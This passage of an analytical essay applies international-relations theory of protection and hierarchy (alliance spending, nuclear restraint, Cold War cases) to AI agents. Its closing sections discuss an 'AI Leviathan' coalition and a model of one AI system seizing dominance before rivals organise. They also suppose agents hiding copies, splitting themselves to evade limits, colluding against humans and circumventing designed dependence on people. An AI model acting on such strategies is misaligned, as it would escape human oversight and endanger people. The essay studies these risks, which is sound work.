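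Aaron Kurz (2013), in *Shared Norms, Hierarchical Maintenance, and International Hierarchy*, tested more systematically whether pressure holds hierarchies together, using data on American hierarchies from 1950 to 2010. Sanctions, military interventions and foreign aid seldom made subordinates more compliant. If fear were the main reason for obedience, punishment should have worked better. The finding also poses a problem for Lake, since a ruler with an accepted right to punish should be able to punish effectively. But it may understate the effect of punishment, because the United States presumably punishes its most stubborn opponents, and threats that work never need to become sanctions.

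Kurz also found that states are more likely to form hierarchies when they share norms. The norms he studied include type of government, economic system, religion, ideology and culture. A country that resembles the United States in these respects may be more willing to accept American bases and also less worried about American power. Its low defence spending would then partly reflect whom it sees as a threat, as Wendt's argument about shared ideas would suggest.

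### What happens when American troops arrive

If protection reduces the need for arms, a country should spend less on defense when American troops arrive and more when they leave. The political scientists Michael Allen, Julie VanDusky-Allen and Michael Flynn have studied the effect of deployments in two papers. *The Localized and Spatial Effects of US Troop Deployments on Host-State Defense* (2016) covers the years 1951 to 2003. Countries without an American alliance tended to spend less when they hosted troops, but NATO members consistently spent more. Because the United States chooses where to send its soldiers, the researchers also estimated a model in which deployments and spending could each influence the other.

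In the second paper, *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2017) analysed 6,052 country-years between 1950 and 2005. They reasoned that a host with American troops next door has less to fear, since the United States restrains its neighbours too. They therefore let the effect of troops in a country depend on the average number in the countries around it.

The table below converts their estimates into percentage points of GDP. The figures for American troops in a country assume that its neighbours host 3,000 American soldiers on average, and the figures for American troops in neighbouring countries assume that the country itself hosts none.

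| Group | Country-years | American troops in the country double | American troops in neighbouring countries double | Neighbours' own defence spending rises by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No American alliance | 4,058 | −0.28 | +0.46 | +0.26 |
| Allies outside NATO | 1,273 | −0.01 (no clear effect) | +0.04 (no clear effect) | +0.01 |
| NATO members | 721 | +0.04 | −0.07 (no clear effect) | +0.09 |

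The average country spent about 3% of GDP on defence, so these changes are moderate at most. The largest effect for all countries together is half a percentage point for nearly three times as many troops. Allen and colleagues describe it as the effect of every 1% more troops, but it is the effect of a one-unit increase in the logarithm of troops.

Only countries without an alliance clearly cut their defence spending when troops arrived, and even that effect is not statistically significant in the years after the Cold War. In Egypt, one of the paper's examples, the number of American troops grew from 136 to more than 1,000 by 1982, after the 1979 peace treaty with Israel, and defence spending fell from around 4% of GDP to just over 1% in the 1990s. The treaty explains this fall at least as well as the troops do, because it ended Egypt's conflict with its most dangerous neighbour.

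The null result for allies outside NATO is a problem for Lake's theory because this group includes Japan and much of Latin America, where the United States had some of its most hierarchical relationships. One plausible explanation is that the alliance already guaranteed these states' protection, so a few thousand more soldiers added nothing. If so, the promise of protection matters more than the troops stationed there, and troop numbers are a poor measure of protection for the states with the firmest promises.

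In NATO the relationship was reversed, and more American troops went with higher defence spending by allies. An ally that was simply free riding would have cut its own forces instead. Allen and colleagues argue that the United States used its authority over these relatively rich allies to make them contribute more. A host that spent too little risked losing its American troops to a neighbour, and this threat was more credible if the neighbours already had bases to receive them. If Allen and colleagues are right, authority can raise defence spending as well as lower it, depending on what the protector wants. However, a common danger could have produced the same pattern even if the United States had demanded nothing. When the Soviet Union looked more threatening, the United States had reason to send more troops and Europeans had reason to buy more weapons. The study controls for several kinds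 of threat, but only roughly.

A country with no alliance and no American troops on its soil spends more on its military as American deployments around it grow. This is the most worrying effect for anyone who hopes to pacify a region one state at a time, because troops that reassure their host can look like a threat to its neighbors, especially those on bad terms with the United States. The result resembles the security dilemma, except that the protector has caused it. The effect fades as the country hosts more American troops itself and disappears at about 20,000.

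Alliances also seem to weaken the security dilemma between neighbours. When its neighbours' average defence spending rises by one percentage point of GDP, a country without an American alliance raises its own by about a quarter of a point. NATO members respond about a third as strongly, and other American allies hardly at all. This difference may be better evidence for the value of a guarantee than the level of spending is, because reactions to neighbours' spending drive arms races. Part of the difference surely arises because a NATO member's neighbours are usually NATO members too, and few governments feel threatened when an ally spends more on defence.

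### Allies that gave up the bomb

A country that cuts its army can rebuild it within a few years. It relies more heavily on its protector when it forgoes nuclear weapons, because they are the only weapons that might let a middle power deter a superpower alone. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons have depended on American ones instead.

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber (2014) tested whether guarantees contribute to this restraint. They combined a statistical comparison of states with a case study of South Korea, and found that states with a guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The comparison is demanding because protectors tend to give guarantees to threatened states, which have the most reason to want a bomb.

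In South Korea, the effect of protection depended heavily on whether the guarantee looked reliable. The United States withdrew one of its two divisions from the country in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee, doubting American protection, began a secret nuclear weapons programme. Washington later pressed him to abandon the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium, and made clear that the alliance was at stake. He gave up the plant in 1976, and fear of losing American protection altogether helped to stop the programme.

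Gene Gerzhoy (2015) builds a general argument from this second mechanism in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*. He points out that a guarantee alone has no clear effect on a threatened ally. The ally might feel safe enough to go without nuclear weapons, or it might want them because it doubts that its patron would risk its own cities in a nuclear war. Gerzhoy argues that the patron restrains the ally by threatening to abandon it if it pursues nuclear weapons. His main case is West Germany, which had nuclear ambitions but signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 after sustained American pressure.

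On Gerzhoy's account, the protector promises protection only if the ally limits its own weapons. In the equation, the protector offers a high *G* if *D* stays below *L*, and withdraws all of it otherwise. The ally complies if it values that protection more than the weapons it could build. Such a bargain can hold for decades even if the ally doesn't believe the protector has a right to command, provided that the ally has no other source of protection. West Germany had none, and it faced the Soviet army across its eastern border. But threatening to leave also gives the ally another reason to want its own weapons.

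## When protected states rearm or revolt

West Germany gave up the bomb partly because it feared losing American protection, but France built nuclear weapons despite having the same guarantee. Protection can also stop substituting for a state's own power when the protector withdraws, demands too much or makes the state reckless. The results vary considerably, and some states that defied their protector still relied on it for defence.

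### France stops trusting the guarantee

France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, but that promise became harder to believe once the Soviet Union had missiles that could reach American cities. In 1961 President Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. Kennedy could offer assurances, but they could not bind a later president in a nuclear crisis. France already distrusted the United States for forcing it and Britain to abandon their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, and the French bomb project sped up after that.

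De Gaulle probably had other motives besides doubt about the guarantee. In 1958 he had proposed that the United States, Britain and France direct Western strategy together, and President Eisenhower turned him down. De Gaulle wanted a higher rank for France, as Kang's theory of status would suggest, and a firmer American promise would not have given it that.

In March 1966 de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's command and gave foreign troops about a year to leave France. The alliance moved its headquarters to Belgium, but France remained a party to the treaty. The withdrawal carried little risk because American troops stayed in West Germany, and a Soviet army heading for Paris would have had to fight them first.

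The break is hard to see in France's total defence spending, which fell as a share of GDP during the 1960s because the war in Algeria had ended. But during that time France was paying for a nuclear force that duplicated what its protector offered. A state's military purchases can therefore be better evidence of distrust than its total defence spending.

### Compliance or lost trust?

European governments now have similar doubts, and they are spending far more. According to NATO (2026), its European members and Canada spent 1.4% of their combined GDP on defence in 2014 and 2.3% in 2025, after spending rose nearly 20% in real terms in one year. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), a review by an Estonian research centre, reports that NATO expects spending of about $634 billion, or 2.53% of GDP, in 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Global military spending rise continues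 as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) reports that European members' spending rose faster in 2025 than at any time since 1953, because Europeans want to rely more on themselves and the United States is pressing them to pay more.

A subordinate may spend more on defense because its protector told it to, in which case it is still obeying, or because it no longer expects help, in which case it has begun to leave the exchange.

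A small change to the equation for defence spending shows why the total can't settle the matter. As before, *N* is the protection a state needs and *G* is what the protector offers. Let *q* be the state's estimate of the probability that the protector will deliver, and *F* the minimum spending that the protector demands. Then

*D* = max(*F*, *N* − *qG*)

If *N* is 4% of GDP, *G* is 3%, *q* is 0.9 and the protector demands nothing, the state spends 1.3%. Its spending rises to 2.2% if *q* falls to 0.6, if the protector sets *F* at 2.2%, or if a more dangerous enemy raises *N* to 4.9%.

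Russia has raised *N*. European allies and Canada increased their spending by 33% in real terms between 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, and 2022, when it invaded the rest of Ukraine. They added another 54% by 2025, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) from CSIS, an American think tank. About two-thirds of the total increase came before Donald Trump returned to office in 2025.

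The United States has raised *F* as well. At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO members agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence and related projects by 2035. Core defence must receive 3.5% of GDP, and the rest can go to projects such as protecting infrastructure. CSIS reports that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, criticised allies in June 2026 for lacking a credible path to the target. He announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and said the United States would make its "annual NATO dues" depend on whether others met their targets.

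Many NATO allies spend as if they were meeting a demand. According to ICDS, 24 members spent more than 2% of GDP in 2025, NATO's target since 2014, but 12 of them only just passed it. A government that had lost faith in its protector would have no particular reason to stop there. SIPRI (2026) cites reports that Italy tried to count a bridge to Sicily as military-related spending, which might satisfy a protector but would do little to stop an invasion.

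Washington also appears to be rewarding compliance. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reports that the United States will probably withdraw about 5,000 of its roughly 80,000 troops in Europe. Allies had feared a cut of up to 25,000, and people familiar with the plans attributed the smaller cut to allies' higher spending.

Denmark is one of the allies with most reason to worry about their protector, the United States. Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026) lists American overtures towards Greenland, a Danish territory, among the sources of friction in the alliance. Danish military spending rose by 46% in 2025, but Greenland need not explain much of that increase, since Norway had no such dispute and raised its spending by 49%.

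Europeans' arrangements with France show distrust more clearly. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron offered neighbouring countries "forward deterrence", under which nuclear-capable French aircraft would deploy temporarily to allied bases and allies would join French nuclear exercises. Reuters (2026) linked the worry behind the offer to Trump's rapprochement with Russia and his harsher treatment of allies. France will also enlarge its arsenal of about 290 warheads, its first increase since 1992 (CSIS, *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, 2026).

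Ten European countries, including Britain, Germany and Poland, had joined France's nuclear-deterrence scheme by October, according to Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that Sweden, a NATO member only since 2024, held its first exercise under the scheme in November, without nuclear weapons.

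The Hague targets did not require a second nuclear protector. French officials argue that their deterrent could be more credible than the American one because the security of France's neighbours matters far more to France than to the United States. De Gaulle used the same reasoning to doubt American protection of France. Now that France is the protector, its partners can ask whether a French president would risk the destruction of Paris to defend Warsaw. They will have no vote, because France alone will decide when to use its weapons.

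Macron, however, consulted Washington beforehand and presented the plan as an addition to American protection. One of its purposes, according to Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026), is to prevent proliferation, so France is offering a guarantee partly to keep its neighbours from building their own bombs. The three Baltic states, which would suffer most if the United States abandoned them, have not joined. They may still trust the American promise more than a French one, or they may fear that seeking an alternative would weaken the American promise. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, warns that careless coordination with NATO could increase anxiety about the American guarantee.

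Conventional purchases are harder to interpret. Macron wants a European early-warning system that would reduce reliance on American equipment. NATO's joint purchases announced in July 2026 include Airbus refuelling aircraft and Swedish radar planes, but also American Triton drones. European governments have cancelled the Future Combat Air System, a joint fighter project that would have made them more independent. The United States also wants Europeans to take over more of their own defence, so they may be complying with American wishes even when they buy equipment that makes them less dependent on the United States.

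Most of the rise in spending looks like a response to Russia and to American demands, while the nuclear arrangements suggest that trust in American protection has fallen. European governments seem to be hedging by spending what the United States asks while looking for a second protector in case the United States does not defend them.

South Korea shows fewer signs of leaving. Its military spending was $47.8 billion in 2025, or 2.6% of GDP. That was 2.6% more than in 2024, while spending across Asia and Oceania rose by 8.1%. SIPRI attributes South Korea's increase largely to a system of missile defence, pre-emptive strike and retaliation aimed at North Korea. The system would give South Korea some independence, since it could retaliate without waiting for Washington, but it uses conventional weapons.

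In a joint fact sheet with the United States in November 2025, South Korea planned to raise defence spending to 3.5% of GDP and promised to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030. The United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. A country preparing to leave the alliance would be unlikely to make so much of its rearmament depend on its protector's consent. Whether South Korea builds nuclear weapons is a better test of its trust in the United States, and so far it has refrained, as it did after Park abandoned his programme in the 1970s.

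### South America without a referee

Wars between states have been rare in South America, but there were three between 1932 and 1941. Bolivia and Paraguay fought over the Chaco, a dry lowland that both claimed, and perhaps 100,000 people died. Colombia and Peru fought over the Amazon town of Leticia, and Peru later invaded Ecuador.

Butt (2013), in *Anarchy and Hierarchy in International Relations*, attributes these wars to the retreat of the United States. Like Lake, Butt thinks powerful states provide order to weaker ones in return for their acquiescence, and he includes settling disputes as part of that order. A state with a grievance has less reason to fight if a stronger power will hear its case and enforce the decision. When the United States stopped doing this, the region's governments returned to self-help.

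The Chaco dispute allows an unusually direct comparison. Paraguayan troops attacked a Bolivian fort there in December 1928, and both countries prepared for war. A commission meeting in Washington under an American general got them to restore the earlier positions. The two countries clashed over the same land again in 1932. Diplomats in Washington tried to mediate, but this time nobody made the parties comply, and the fighting lasted until 1935.

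One possible objection is that two of the wars began before 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt announced his Good Neighbor policy, which renounced intervention in Latin America. But the American retreat had already started under Herbert Hoover, who was withdrawing marines from Nicaragua and had little interest in new commitments during the Depression. A more serious objection is that the Depression could have caused both the retreat and the wars, since it led the United States to withdraw from the region and destabilised South American governments at the same time.

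The case also qualifies the claim that protected states disarm. Bolivia signed a large arms contract with the British company Vickers in 1926, while Washington was still active in the region's disputes. American mediation may have kept Bolivia from using the weapons in 1928, but a mediator can prevent a war without making either side confident enough to stop preparing for one.

### Iraq and the limits of command

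In early 2003 the United States wanted to invade Iraq from the north as well as the south, which meant moving about 62,000 troops through Turkey. Turkey was a NATO ally with American forces already on its soil, and Washington offered it billions of dollars in aid. On 1 March, more Turkish legislators voted for the deployment than against it, but abstentions left the motion just short of the majority it needed. The United States had to invade without the northern route. France and Germany refused to support the war.

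Lake, who calls the war ill-advised, criticises the Bush administration for pressing other countries to choose sides in what many Americans saw as a global battle. In his terms, the United States gave a command outside the range many of its subordinates accepted. They had agreed to American leadership in defending Europe, which did not commit them to an invasion in the Middle East.

Lake's theory predicts that a protector that abuses its authority will lose it, and this partly happened. In April 2003 France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg proposed a European military headquarters separate from NATO, though other governments reduced the plan to a small planning staff. But the allies did not rearm, and by 2014 defence spending by NATO's European members and Canada had fallen to 1.4% of GDP. Turkey accepted NATO air-defence missiles and surveillance aircraft to protect it from a possible Iraqi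 attack in the same weeks that its parliament was refusing the American request.

So the allies refused to obey the United States but kept relying on it for protection. The Iraq war had shown them that the United States might demand too much, but gave them little reason to think they would be abandoned if Russia attacked. In the equation, *q* and *N* had barely changed. Low defence spending is therefore poor evidence that a protector's latest commands are legitimate.

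The invasion had a different effect on some states outside American protection. North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January, said in April that the war proved the need for a powerful deterrent, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Libya acted as if it had drawn the opposite lesson and agreed in December 2003 to give up its weapons programmes. An overreaching protector can frighten outsiders into arming or disarming, so their obedience after a show of force is not evidence that they accept its authority.

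### China refuses to be the junior partner

China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance in 1950. The Soviet Union sent thousands of advisers, helped build more than a hundred industrial plants and in 1957 promised China a prototype atomic bomb. China accepted Soviet leadership of the communist world. This looks like the exchange Lake describes, although Mao Zedong, unlike East Germany's leaders, had his own army and revolution and did not owe his position to Soviet troops.

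The terms became a problem in 1958, when the Soviet Union proposed a joint submarine fleet and a radio station on Chinese soil for communicating with its own submarines. Soviet officials described this as cooperation, but Mao took it as a demand for control and berated the Soviet ambassador. A few weeks later, China began shelling Quemoy, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. Mao had not told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about the plan when they met in Beijing earlier that summer, even though an American response could have drawn the Soviet Union into a nuclear war.

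In June 1959 the Soviet Union told China that it would not deliver the prototype bomb. It withdrew its advisers the following year. China continued alone, gave its bomb project the code name 596 after the year and month of the refusal, and tested the weapon in October 1964. Five years later Chinese and Soviet soldiers were killing each other on the border, and the Soviet Union was moving dozens of divisions there.

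Moscow had withdrawn help from China when it would not accept limits, a move similar to the threat that worked on West Germany. It probably failed because China could tolerate going it alone. In Lake's exchange, a subordinate accepts authority while *v* − *k*, the value of the order the protector provides minus what the subordinate loses by obeying, is at least *s*, the value of going it alone. West Germany's *s* was very low. China's was higher because it was vast and had just fought the United States to a stalemate in Korea. Withdrawing aid lowered *v*, but China could still bear independence.

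Independence was still expensive for China. From 1964 it built factories deep in its interior, where they were harder for bombers to reach, and spent a large share of its national investment on places with few roads or customers.

The dispute was ideological throughout, and the ideological quarrel can't be separated cleanly from the quarrel over terms. Mao objected to Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin and his search for coexistence with the West. But ideology also determined who could command whom, because the leading communist party claimed the right to say what communism required. Kang's theory fits this case well because the two governments no longer agreed on their relative rank, and the weaker one would not defer to a partner it considered no better qualified to lead.

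### Taiwan and the risks of a firm promise

Protection can make a state reckless, a problem economists call moral hazard. Lake expects a milder form even in a peaceful hierarchy. Subordinate states may bargain hard with one another and create considerable ill will, because they trust the dominant state to stop a dispute from becoming a war.

Taiwan shows the protector's dilemma. When the United States signed a defence treaty with Chiang Kai-shek's government in 1954, it also made him agree not to use force against the mainland without American consent, except in an emergency. The treaty lapsed after Washington recognised the government in Beijing. The law that replaced it commits the United States to supplying defensive weapons but leaves open whether it would fight. This ambiguity is meant to make China hesitate to attack and Taiwan hesitate to provoke an attack.

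President George W. Bush briefly departed from it. In April 2001 he said that the United States would do whatever it took to help Taiwan defend itself, and offered a large package of weapons. In 2002 Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, said there was one country on each side of the Taiwan Strait, and in 2003 he planned a referendum that Beijing saw as a step towards independence. Taiwan's legislature spent years blocking the budget for much of the American package. In December 2003 Bush publicly rebuked Chen, with the Chinese premier beside him. Chen softened the referendum but still held it.

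Taiwan was spending less on its own defense and taking more diplomatic risk, as one would expect from moral hazard. But Chen also faced a close election and led a party that wanted a separate Taiwanese identity, so he might have done the same without Bush's promise.

A simple model shows why the protector can't solve the problem merely by choosing how firm to be. Suppose that a subordinate gains *w* from a provocation if the protector backs it and loses *l* if it stands alone. It does well to provoke its neighbour if

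*q* > *l* / (*w* + *l*)

With *w* = 1 and *l* = 9, the threshold for provocation is 0.9. With the same invented needs as before, the subordinate will keep its own spending at or below 1.6% of GDP only if *q* is at least 0.8. The protector can therefore discourage arming without encouraging provocation by aiming for a reliability between 0.8 and 0.9. If the prize *w* rises to 3, the threshold drops to 0.75. No single level of reliability can then prevent both problems, and the protector must accept either more arming or more provocation.

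The protector can escape this problem by making its promise conditional, so that *q* is high if the subordinate is the victim and low if the subordinate started the fight. The 1954 agreement with Chiang was an attempt at this. A conditional promise works only if the protector can tell who started a dispute and the subordinate accepts that judgement. In Taiwan's case, even what counts as provocation is disputed, since Beijing objects to votes and speeches as well as weapons.

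Ambiguity also has a drawback, because a state that can't be sure of help has reason to arm. Taiwan's military spending rose by 14% in 2025, its largest increase since at least 1988, and its government promised to work towards spending 5% of GDP by 2030. Growing Chinese military pressure explains much of this. But Trump had also told Taiwan to spend 10% of GDP, so here again a protector's demand and a subordinate's doubts both encourage rearmament.

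### Two blocs and one arms race

Even if every subordinate is content, protection may not reduce total arms. During the Cold War, France and West Germany stopped preparing to fight each other, and Hungary and Romania mostly did too. The main exception was Greece and Turkey, which kept arming against each other inside NATO. In 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup there backed by Greece's military rulers. Meanwhile, the American nuclear arsenal reached about 31,000 warheads in the 1960s, and the Soviet arsenal reached about 40,000 in the 1980s.

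Nobody had authority over the two protectors, so the security dilemma they suppressed within their blocs continued between them. A similar problem could arise if competing owners of AI agents each kept order only among their own agents.

A protector's extra spending to defend its subordinates can exceed what they save on their own defence. If ten subordinates, each with an economy of size 1, cut their defence spending from 4% to 2%, together they save 0.2. If their protector has an economy of size 10 and raises its own spending from 4% to 7% to defend them against a rival, it spends an extra 0.3, so the bloc's total spending rises by 0.1. Lake's comparison of subordinates with other states would still show a success, because it measures each subordinate's budget separately.

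German military spending fell after the Cold War, which suggests that rivalry with the Soviet bloc had kept it high even under American protection. Spending dropped below 2% of GDP after 1990 and did not exceed that level again until 2025, SIPRI reports. American protection continued after the bloc collapsed, so a change in the guarantee can't easily explain the drop.

Superpower rivalry also did the most damage where neither superpower had a settled claim. Lake gives this as one reason India and Pakistan managed their rivalry worse than Argentina and Brazil. The superpowers competed more deeply in South Asia, whereas South America was already in an American sphere of influence when the Cold War began. Clearer boundaries between hierarchies may therefore reduce fighting, though they do so by leaving the states inside them with fewer choices.

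Rival protectors can restrain themselves without a common ruler. Starting in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties that limited their missiles and later cut them. They used satellites and inspections to check compliance. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

A protector's new defences may add to the pressure on other states, including its own allies, to enlarge their arsenals. France expects the planned American missile shield, the Golden Dome, to set off a competition in missile defence. As CSIS explains in its analysis of Macron's speech, if other powers respond with better shields, France will need more warheads to be sure of getting through.

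### Which condition failed

The exchange lasts only if the protector provides enough order without demanding too much in return, the subordinate believes the protector will continue to do so, and the subordinate keeps its own commitments. The Cold War blocs could meet these conditions and still engage in an arms race with each other, because the exchange did not cover relations between protectors.

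| Case | Condition violated | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1960–1966 | The subordinate must believe that the protector will deliver | France built nuclear weapons and left NATO's command |
| European allies, 2025–2026 | The same belief, weakened but not lost | Allies spent more, partly at American request, and sought French nuclear protection as well |
| South Korea, 2025–2026 | None clearly violated so far | It rearmed with American consent and built no nuclear weapons |
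| South America, 1932–1941 | The protector must keep supplying order | Disputes became wars |
| Iraq, 2003 | The protector's commands must stay within the range that subordinates accept | Several allies refused to help but did not rearm |
| China, 1958–1964 | The terms must be worth more to the subordinate than independence | China built its own bomb and later fought its former protector |
| Taiwan, 2001–2004 | The subordinate must not use protection to take risks at the protector's expense | The protector publicly rebuked it |
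| Cold War blocs | None within the exchange, but no authority covered both protectors | The protectors raced each other |

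## What protection could and could not change for AI agents

An AI agent that handles orders for an online shop needs extra computing power during sales. If it can't count on renting more at short notice, it has reason to hold a large reserve all year. A guaranteed supply at a fixed price would make most of that reserve unnecessary. Similarly, Jervis expected that guaranteed access to raw materials would remove one of Japan's motives for expansion.

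An authority could guarantee more than computing power. It could defend agents against attack, for example by keeping a clean copy of each one and restoring it after an intrusion, so that no agent needs to hide copies of itself on other machines. It could enforce agreements, so that an agent can pay a supplier in advance without first finding a way to hurt a supplier that cheats. It could also settle disputes over who controls an account or a server before the rivals lock each other out.

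In return for protection, agents and their operators would accept limits on the resources they hold, let inspectors check that they comply, and obey rulings that go against them. These obligations are burdensome, but each agent benefits when the others meet theirs. If inspectors can confirm that a rival holds no more than it is allowed, an agent has less reason to prepare for the worst.

Such an exchange would mainly reduce power-seeking that comes from fear of other agents. It would do less to reduce power-seeking that arises because resources are useful for almost any task, or because selection favours agents that gather them.

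### A coalition against the strongest agent

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known proposal of this kind, in which many AI agents would delegate power to a common institution in exchange for protection and order. Hendrycks calls this institution an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate violence. Its members would be AI agents and humans who consent to have it represent them.

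Hendrycks takes his model from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. In a troop of capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. Human groups are often more equal because weaker individuals band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, which Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Weapons help, since a small person with a pistol can defeat a large one. Hendrycks argues that AI agents with quite different goals could similarly cooperate to stop any one of them from seizing too much control. He wants developers to build the technical means for this cooperation early, because the internet's designers did not plan for security and decades of patches have not made up for it.

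The proposal differs from the hierarchies that Lake studied. Lake's dominant state is much stronger than each of its subordinates, whereas in Boehm's groups the weak restrain the strong, which is closer to the balancing that Waltz recommended. An American ally could keep a small army and rely on the United States to do most of the fighting. Members of a coalition of equals have no such protector, so they and their common institution must together keep enough power to defeat the strongest outsider. The evidence that protected states spend less on arms therefore applies only partly to the proposal.

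Hendrycks acknowledges that a Leviathan is useless if one agent is stronger than all the others combined, and that power often concentrates at the top. The limit is tighter if some agents stay out. Suppose that the strongest agent holds a share *h* of all power, and that agents holding a fraction *j* of the remaining power join the coalition. If power simply adds up, the coalition is stronger only if

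*j* > *h* / (1 − *h*)

When the strongest agent holds 30% of all power, the coalition needs 43% of the rest. If the strongest agent holds 40%, the coalition needs two-thirds of the rest, and at 50%, even a coalition of all the other agents isn't enough.

The coalition also has to be ready in time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this problem in a draft paper on whether one powerful AI system or several will survive. The first system needs time *A* to prepare an attack. A rival starts after a lag *L* and needs time *D* to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds if *A* < *L* + *D*. With average values of 6 for the attack, 60 for the lag and 3 for the defence, and a modest spread around each, the first system almost always wins. If the attack takes 30 and the lag is 15, it wins about 0.3% of the time. A coalition may therefore come too late if agents start to organise it only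 once a dominant agent has appeared.

The discussion of cyberattacks also suggests how a common defender could help. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in a system, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws is much safer. A small agent lacks those resources, but an authority guarding thousands of agents that run similar software could spread the cost among them, as the United States does with its bases and several allies.

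Hendrycks worries most that agents able to cooperate against a dominant agent could also collude against humans. He therefore wants the Leviathan to depend on people, and compares this to the relationship between corals and the algae living inside them. The coral shelters the algae, and the algae give the coral as much as 90% of the organic material they produce. He admits that humans may have little to offer advanced AI systems. Developers could make the systems depend on human wellbeing to function, but he expects that, under evolutionary pressure, the systems would eventually get around this. This dependence on humans is the weakest part of the proposal, because the selection he fears among individual agents would also act on the members of the Leviathan.

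*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) is more pessimistic about groups of agents. It conjectures that lasting peace probably requires every advanced agent to prefer peace to confrontation, since a single exception may cause conflict. A Leviathan would need to make confrontation unattractive even to agents that would otherwise choose it.

### Two agents and a guarantee

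A small example with invented numbers illustrates how much a guarantee could save and where the saving stops.

Two agents hold 100 units of resources each. Each risks losing *V* = 80 units to the other and can spend some of its resources on defence. If one agent spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, its expected loss is *V* times the rival's share of total spending. Its payoff is therefore

100 − *x* − *V* · *y* / (*x* + *y*)

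An agent should keep spending until one more unit reduces its expected loss by one unit, which happens when *V* · *y* / (*x* + *y*)² = 1. Both agents are in the same position, so they spend the same amount. Setting *x* = *y* gives *x* = *V*/4 = 20. Each then has an expected loss of 40 and a payoff of 40.

The spending is wasted, because if each agent spent 1 unit instead of 20, the shares would still be equal, the expected loss would still be 40, and each agent would end up with 59. Neither agent can safely cut back alone, because its share would fall. This is a security dilemma even though neither agent gains anything from attacking.

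If a protector covers a fraction *g* = 0.75 of any loss, each agent has only 20 units at stake and spends (1 − *g*)*V*/4 = 5. Its expected loss is 10, and its payoff rises to 85. It could pay dues of up to 45 without becoming worse off than under self-help. In the inequality used earlier for Lake's exchange, *v* is 85, *s* is 40, and the cost of compliance *k* can't exceed 45.

A protector that reimburses losses pays out 30 units per agent on average, so it must charge at least that much. The two sides can bargain over the 15 units above that, which is the amount each agent saves on defence. The range is wider if the protector can prevent attacks for less than it would spend reimbursing the losses.

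The figure of 45 assumes that both agents join or neither does. If only one is covered, solving the two spending conditions together gives spending of 3.2 for the covered agent and 12.8 for the other. The uncovered agent pays no dues, but its payoff still rises from 40 to 71.2 because its rival is less heavily armed. Joining would raise its payoff to 85 before dues, so it would pay at most 13.8, less than the 30 that its cover costs. A purely voluntary authority could therefore have trouble recruiting a second member, for the same reason that American leaders feared free riding in Europe. An authority could address this by making membership compulsory, or by offering protection only if everyone joins.

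Agents spend more when they doubt the guarantee. If both believe it will hold only half the time, they act as though it covered 37.5% of the loss, and each spends 12.5. This removes half of the saving, even if the protector would have paid every time.

So far, resources spent on defence have had no other use. But servers that help an agent survive an attack can also help with its task. Suppose that each unit spent also advances the agent's own goals by *b*. The real cost of a unit is then only 1 − *b*, and spending becomes

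*x* = (1 − *g*)*V* / (4(1 − *b*))

| Value of each unit for the agent's own goals (*b*) | Spending without the guarantee | Spending with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 100 (all it has) | 50 |
| 1 | 100 (all it has) | 100 (all it has) |

At *b* = 0.5 the guarantee still cuts spending by three-quarters. At 0.9, a protected agent builds up more than twice as much as an unprotected agent that cares only about safety. Once *b* reaches 1, each unit returns at least as much as the agent spends on it, and protection no longer restrains the agent. The authority would then need to enforce limits on what agents may hold, or developers would need to give agents different goals.

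Selection can have a similar effect without any agent calculating *b*, if operators keep copying whichever agents bring in the most.

### How AI agents differ from states

Unlike a state, an agent can duplicate itself. Hendrycks imagines AI systems copying and editing their own code, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times an hour. In one respect this makes protection easier, because an agent with a secure backup loses less when an attacker destroys one copy. But it also makes rules that apply to each agent easy to evade. If an authority guarantees every agent 10 units of computing power, an agent that splits into ten copies can claim 100. A coalition that gives each member one vote has the same problem. Copying could also change the balance of power within hours, while a state usually needs years to build an army.

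Agents also work for operators, whose motives may differ from their own. Hendrycks describes companies relaxing an instruction such as "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law" because the looser version gives an agent more options. Protecting that agent from attack wouldn't change what its operator wants. The exchange would have to bind the operator too, who may care much more about next quarter's sales than about the agent's survival. But an agent that faithfully serves a cautious operator may stay within limits even if nobody protects it.

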